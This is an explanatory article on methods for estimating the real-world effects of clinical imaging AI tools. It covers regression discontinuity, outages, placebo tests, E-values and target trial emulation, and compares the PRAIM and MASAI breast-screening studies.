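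Archived scores can also show that the patients have changed. Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*, studied incidental emboli in cancer patients, using earlier patients as the comparison. According to a summary by Aidoc, the tool's maker, radiologists missed 47 of 105 emboli (44.8%) without AI and 1 of 38 (2.6%) with it. The totals in the summary indicate that the AI scored the earlier scans too.

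Radiologists reported emboli at about the same rate with and without AI, even though the miss rate fell sharply. They reported 58 emboli in 7,757 scans (0.75%) without AI and 37 in 3,979 (0.93%) with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The miss rate fell so far partly because the scans in the AI period contained fewer known emboli, 1.0% instead of 1.4%. Patients may have had fewer emboli in that period, or the search for missed ones may have worked differently in the two periods.

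Radiologists in the Dublin study reported 35 incidental emboli in the AI period, and the tool had flagged 21 of them. The other 14 amount to 0.25% of scans, compared with 0.35% for all 17 emboli reported in 2022, the year before. The researchers suggest that having the tool may have made radiologists look more carefully at the arteries. They did not run the tool on the 2022 scans. Doing so would show how many of the 17 emboli it would have flagged, and so whether radiologists became better at finding the ones it misses.

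### Patients just above and below a threshold

A regression discontinuity design compares patients who score just above the tool's alert threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups should be almost alike, except that only the first gets an alert. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and the gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of the alert. The design doesn't require data from hospitals without the tool.

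Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) worked out the method in detail for a hospital alert in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. At Stanford Hospital, software recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and go through a checklist.

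Fewer than 1,000 of the 9,938 patients had a highest score within seven points of the alert threshold. Among these patients, the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated change in the death rate was a fall of 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6.

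The team found no jump in age or previous illness at the threshold, and patients did not bunch on one side of it. The researchers also repeated the analysis with silent scores, from wards and periods without the alert, and found no clear jump (+2.7 points, −3.7 to 9.1). The main result is still fragile, because the interval includes zero when the analysis covers more than nine points on either side of the threshold. The outcome also depends partly on staff decisions. If a nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient no longer feel the need to call the emergency team, the count falls even if the patient is no better.

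The design would suit an embolism tool if the vendor stored the score behind each prediction, but the American vendor supplied only a yes or no. The estimate would apply to scans on which the tool is least certain, such as those with a small clot or a blurred artery. It would provide little information about large clots that score far above the threshold. It would also leave out any effect on readers' general habits, since the same readers interpret scans on both sides of the threshold.

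### Outages and routing faults

When the AI server fails for a day, patients have their scans read without it for a reason unrelated to how ill they are. Researchers can compare these patients with others scanned at the same hours and on the same weekdays when the tool was working. Published studies that do this for imaging AI are hard to find.

Deaths are far too rare to be the outcome in a study of outages. In late 2022, the eight embolism sites together performed about 50 scans a day, so a complete ten-day outage would affect around 50 patients whose scans the tool would have flagged. Turnaround times and diagnoses are more realistic outcomes. An outage also doesn't show what would have happened if the hospital had never bought the tool, because readers who have come to depend on it may do worse without it than they did before.

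At the Dublin hospital, the tool failed to analyse 21.3% of eligible scans, mostly because a routing fault meant it did not receive certain heart and neck scans. Radiologists reported incidental emboli in 3 of the 1,179 scans it skipped (0.25%) and 32 of the 4,344 it analysed (0.74%). The rate in skipped scans is close to the 0.35% recorded in the year before the hospital adopted the tool, as one would expect if the tool caused the increase.

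But the fault affected only some types of scan, and scan types differ in which patients have them and how much of the lungs they show. A better analysis would compare the change from 2022 to 2023 in the affected scan types with the change in the others. Three emboli are too few for that, and the researchers did not use the fault as an experiment. A larger hospital group with a similar fault could learn more, particularly if it recorded when the fault was repaired.

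### When the tool changes during the study

A rollout study usually treats "with the tool" as one condition, but vendors keep changing their products. During the embolism study, the vendor connected its platform more closely to the reading queue and the image viewer. The English stroke hospitals used version 10 or 11 of the Brainomix software and upgraded when the company's policy required it. The published estimates are therefore averages over the versions and setups in use during each study.

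Software updates complicate comparisons in a staggered rollout because hospitals that adopt late start with a later version. Site 5 in the embolism study adopted the tool nearly three years after site 1. If the tool helped more at site 5, the cause could be the hospital, its patients or improvements made to the software in between.

An update to the tool often reaches every site within days, so no hospital is left on the old version for comparison. Researchers can instead run both versions on stored scans from before and after the update. Most scans will get the same prediction from both versions, and the update can affect those patients only indirectly, for example by changing the order of the queue. Researchers can therefore focus on patients whose scans only the new version flags, compare their outcomes before and after the update, and subtract the change among patients whose scans both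 versions flag.

Changing the threshold creates a similar group. If the vendor lowers it from 70 to 60, the tool flags scans that score between 60 and 70 after the change but not before.

Hospitals may reasonably want the average effect over several versions, since a contract normally includes updates. But that average describes past versions, and a hospital that buys the tool today will get one that was used for few or none of the patients in the study. Reporting the effect separately for each major version at least shows whether the effect has been growing or shrinking.

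## Testing an estimate for hidden bias

The PRAIM estimate is correct only if readers' choice of viewer depended on nothing beyond the tag and who was reading. The English stroke estimate is correct only if both groups of hospitals would have followed the same trend without the software. Researchers can't prove either assumption from the data, but they can look for signs that either is wrong, calculate how wrong it would have to be to explain the result, and compare the result with a randomised trial.

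### Effects that should be zero

A placebo test repeats the analysis, using the same method, in a setting where the tool can't have had an effect, so the result should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the tool is creating a difference and may also be distorting the real estimate. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe distinguish tests that change the outcome, the treatment or the population. An outcome or group that the tool can't affect is also called a negative control. A study of an embolism tool could use both a negative control outcome and a negative control group.

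| What changes | Placebo test for a CTPA tool | Bias it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Results of blood tests taken before the scan | Patients became sicker or healthier | Doctors may have started testing different patients |
| Treatment | A false adoption date, two years before the real one | Mortality was already changing | It can't detect events that came later, such as the pandemic |
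| Population | Deaths among patients who had an abdominal CT | Changes in staffing or in the recording of deaths | These scans may share a reading queue with the flagged ones |

A good negative control has the same sources of bias as the real comparison. Fractures recorded before the scan would be a poor control in a study of mortality, because they are a weak indicator of how ill patients were when they were scanned.

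### PRAIM's placebo result

In PRAIM, the placebo "intervention" changed cancer detection by 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to +11.6%). Eisemann and colleagues interpret this as showing no residual confounding. The estimate is reassuringly small, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion. If bias had inflated detection by 11.6%, the true increase would be about 5% (1.176 / 1.116 = 1.054). The test therefore can't rule out a bias that accounts for two-thirds of the reported 17.6% gain, or a bias in the other direction, which would mean AI increased detection more than reported.

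Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show how much can be learned from a pass. Write p₀ for the probability that the test finds a significant effect when there is no bias, and p₁ for the probability that it does so when there is a bias of a given size. After a pass,

odds of no bias = earlier odds × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

PRAIM's placebo interval implies a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If bias had produced half of the reported gain, the test would have detected it only about 36% of the time. With p₀ at the usual 5%, a pass therefore multiplies the odds of no bias by 0.95 / 0.64, or about 1.5. If no bias and a bias of this size were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the chance of no bias from 50% to 60%. The placebo estimate was close to zero, and using its exact value instead of just the pass raises that chance to about 74%.

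Even this assumes that the test could detect the bias. The article doesn't explain how the team constructed the placebo, but it lists DoWhy, a free library for causal analysis, among its software. DoWhy's *Refute the obtained estimate* describes a placebo test that replaces the real treatment with an independent random variable. That variable is unrelated to how suspicious a scan looks, so its estimated effect should be near zero however selectively radiologists chose their viewer. Such a test can expose a faulty analysis method but not a hidden confounder. Eisemann and colleagues describe their test as retaining any residual confounding from reading behaviour, which suggests that they used a more demanding version.

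They also tested their causal graph, which implies 12 statements that two variables are unrelated after adjusting for certain others. All 12 held in the data, but none of them can test the link between the choice of viewer and cancer detection, because the graph allows the viewer to affect detection. All 12 could therefore hold even if an unrecorded feature of the image influenced both.

The public PRAIM data allow a more informative check. The software gave neither a normal tag nor an alert to about 102,000 scans in the AI group and 91,000 in the control group. According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists read these scans without AI support, so detection rates should be about the same in both groups after adjustment for readers. A large difference would suggest that readers had chosen a different mix of scans for each viewer. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because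 readers could see that these scans had no normal tag and may have read them more carefully, using time saved on the tagged scans.

### Using the placebo to correct the estimate

Miha Gazvoda argues in *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) that placebo results should be used to correct an estimate and its uncertainty. A simple version divides PRAIM's detection ratio by its placebo ratio, which gives 1.176 / 1.008 = 1.167. The estimated increase in detection falls only from 17.6% to 16.7%, but its confidence interval widens from 5.7–30.8% to about 0–36% because it now reflects the random error in both results. This correction assumes that the placebo comparison has the same bias as the real one and that their random errors are independent.

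Several placebo tests together can show how much results vary when there is no tool. In the American embolism study, researchers could try a series of false adoption dates, using only scans from before the rollout. Suppose that mortality changed at these dates by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction, beyond what chance would explain. The standard error of the real before-and-after difference would then grow from 0.15 to

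√(0.15² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.34 points.

The recorded rise of 0.79 points would be a little over two standard errors from zero, instead of five.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts with an estimate and calculates how much hidden bias would explain it away. One common measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced. For a risk ratio RR, the risk with the tool divided by the risk without it, the formula is

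E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the observed risk ratio (RR) is below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR to calculate the E-value. An E-value of 2 means that an unmeasured confounder could fully explain the result if it were linked to both the use of the tool and the outcome by a risk ratio of 2 each, after adjustment for the variables already in the analysis. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger.

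The formula comes from a limit on how much bias one confounder can create. If the confounder is a times as common in the AI group and makes the outcome b times as likely, it can multiply the observed ratio by at most

a × b / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b to the same value and the limit to RR gives the E-value.

| Result | Ratio | E-value | E-value at the confidence limit nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
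| PRAIM, cancers detected | 1.176 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| English stroke patients, thrombectomy, adjusted | 1.57 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| English stroke patients, thrombectomy, weighted by propensity score | 1.29 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The two stroke ratios are odds ratios. According to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, an odds ratio can approximate the risk ratio when fewer than 15% of patients have the outcome. Only 3–6% of these patients had a thrombectomy, so it is reasonable to treat the odds ratios as risk ratios.

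*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends reporting the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate, naming the likely confounders, and comparing them with measured factors. In the stroke study, the obvious candidate is the doctor's suspicion of a blocked large artery. An E-value of 2.5 offers little reassurance here, because such suspicion could easily make a thrombectomy ten times as likely.

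Suppose that the software has no effect, and that 10% of patients with a suspected blockage have a thrombectomy, compared with 1% of other patients. If doctors suspect a blockage in 46% of the patients whose scans they send to the software and in 25% of the rest, the thrombectomy rates in the two groups are 5.1% and 3.3%, a ratio of about 1.6, which is as large as the one in the study. The adjustment for stroke severity probably accounts for some of this difference in suspicion, but the implausibly large difference in thrombolysis suggests that a lot remains. Confounding could therefore explain the whole patient-level result for thrombectomy.

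An E-value of 1.6 can be misleading if it is read as a threshold for both links, as the measured factors in PRAIM show. Scans without a normal tag were more than 80 times as likely to show cancer as scans with one. When a confounder predicts the outcome that strongly, the limit on the bias is almost equal to a, the imbalance between the groups, so even a slight imbalance matters. Among untagged scans, those above the alert threshold were 1.12 times as common in the AI group. This imbalance can raise the detection ratio by at most 12%, which would explain most but not all of the reported gain. A feature that the software didn't measure could be more unbalanced.

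A higher E-value also doesn't mean a better study, because the formula uses only the size of the estimate. Bias that exaggerates an effect therefore makes it look more robust. When PRAIM's detection rates are adjusted only for the tag, detection is 23% higher with AI, and the E-value is 1.8. Adjusting for readers as well removes a known bias but lowers the E-value to 1.6.

For deaths after a CTPA, even a correct estimate would have a very low E-value. If the tool lowers 30-day mortality from 5.00% to 4.95%, the E-value is 1.11. A confounder that was 11% more common in one group and raised the risk of death by 11% could explain the whole effect. If the tool lowers mortality among patients with flagged scans from 10% to 9.5%, studying only those patients raises the E-value to about 1.3. The E-value covers only confounding, not missing deaths, faulty links or effects on other patients in the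 queue.

### Writing down the trial first

Some biases come from the researchers' own choices, such as when to start counting deaths. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a review of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one such bias. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid them. Researchers first write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy each part as closely as their data allow.

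For an embolism tool, the plan might look like this.

| | Trial one would run | Copy in the linked records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with a CTPA for suspected embolism and none in the previous 30 days | The hospital's order codes, including scans that the tool failed to process |
| Strategies | Tool switched on, with alerts and queue reordering, or switched off | Whether the tool was running at that site on that date |
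| Assignment | Chance decides for each hospital and week | Adoption dates, with adjustment for site, month, hour, order priority and earlier illness |
| Start of follow-up | Arrival of the scan in the reading queue | The arrival time, recorded the same way with and without the tool |
| Outcomes | Death from any cause and major bleeding within 30 days | A death registry and hospital records |
| Comparison | All patients, in the group that chance assigned | All patients, in the group that the site and date determine |

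The start of follow-up is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a tool has no effect and flags 1,000 patients, of whom 20 die within two hours and another 80 within 30 days. At two hours, readers open the alert for a random half of the 980 survivors. Of these 490 patients, 40 die (8.2%). Of the other 510, 60 die (11.8%), because this group includes the 20 who died in the first two hours. Opening the alert appears to prevent more than three deaths per 100 patients. This error is called immortal time bias, because patients had to survive for two hours to enter the first group.

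A trial avoids this bias by assigning patients when follow-up starts, so nobody's group depends on what happens later. PRAIM doesn't fully meet this condition, because radiologists could look at a woman's images before choosing the viewer, and that choice decided her group. The matching trial would assign the viewer at random before anyone opened the images.

The TARGET statement is a 21-item checklist for reporting observational studies that emulate a randomised trial. *JAMA* published it on 3 September 2025, according to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask researchers to describe the intended trial and their emulation of it side by side, state the assumptions behind each estimate and report the results of all additional analyses, which can include negative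 controls and calculations of possible bias. They also advise against the phrase "emulated trial", because readers might think the patients were randomised. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* now asks for the checklist with new submissions of this kind.

A study can follow all 21 items and still be wrong. Writing down the plan above wouldn't separate the embolism tool's effect from the effect of COVID-19. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies using the target* (2026) warns against using TARGET to judge a study's quality. The checklist covers trials that randomise individual patients, but an embolism tool that reorders a shared queue needs a trial that randomises whole hospitals or weeks. A team studying such a tool would have to add details that TARGET doesn't include, such as how many scans of other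 kinds were in the queue.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, provides a result to compare with PRAIM's. In early 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women who attended four sites between April 2021 and December 2022.

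The imaging system randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the most suspicious tenth. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to look at them only at the end of the reading. They were also told to recall women whose scans were in the most suspicious 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

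The same 16 radiologists read scans in both groups. Before each session they rolled a die, reading for the standard group on 1 to 3 and for the AI group on 4 to 6. This prevents the problem that made PRAIM's recall result so sensitive to adjustment for readers. The AI failed to process 342 scans. Two radiologists read these in the usual way, but the women stayed in the AI group for the analysis.

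| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The 8% rise in recalls could be due to chance.

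The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which here included cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just below that margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. That is the best estimate, but the confidence interval extends from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction.

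Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It rose mainly because screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance could explain some of the gap. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later or would never have caused symptoms. Comparing detection in the two groups at the next screening round would help distinguish these two kinds.

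Randomisation also doesn't remove every bias. The radiologists, two of whom were investigators, knew which group they were reading. If they read more carefully with AI because they wanted it to succeed, the tool's estimated effect would include the effect of that extra care.

### Comparing MASAI with PRAIM

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Random | Readers chose |
| AI tool | Transpara | Vara |
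| Reading in the AI group | One radiologist for most scans | Two radiologists, at least one with AI |
| Women | Mostly 40–74 | 50–69 |
| Detection rate without AI, per 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Increase in all cancers detected | 29% (9 to 51) | 17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Increase in invasive cancers | 24% (4 to 48) | 7.8% (−4.3 to 21.3) |
| Increase in cancers confined to the ducts | 51% (3 to 119) | 67.6% (29.6 to 116.8) |

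Both studies found more cancers with AI, and chance could easily explain the difference between their estimates. The trial shows that an increase of this size is possible without radiologists choosing the scans, which makes it less likely that PRAIM's entire gain came from that choice.

But the comparison can't show how much bias remains in PRAIM. Vara's true effect could be 5%, with bias raising the estimate, or 29%, with bias lowering it. MASAI's result is compatible with both because it tested a different tool in a different workflow. The extra cancers were also more often invasive in MASAI (about 70%) than in PRAIM (about 40%). This difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the two gains as the same finding.

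*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) makes a wider comparison, with similar limits. It covers three randomised or paired trials and five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM. In a paired trial, the same scans are read with and without AI. The combined increase in detection with AI was 13% in the trials (95% confidence interval −17% to +55%) and 22% in the non-randomised studies (8% to 37%). Ciurescu and colleagues note that confounding would produce larger gains in non-randomised studies. However, the two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference, and MASAI's estimate is higher than the average of the non-randomised studies.

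The best way to measure an observational method's bias is to run it alongside a trial of the same tool. A screening programme could pick half its sites at random and randomly assign use of the viewer there, while letting readers choose when to use it at the other sites. All sites would use the same software and reading rules. If the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, that would suggest either bias from readers' choices or that the viewer has a different effect on the scans for which readers choose it.

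A trial of an embolism tool would need millions of patients to measure its effect on deaths. A hospital group could instead switch the tool on and off by the week, measure how quickly radiologists report scans and whether patients receive anticoagulants, and check whether its observational method gives the same results. Matching results would not show that the method works for mortality, because a pandemic or a change in how the hospital records deaths can alter measured mortality without affecting reporting times.
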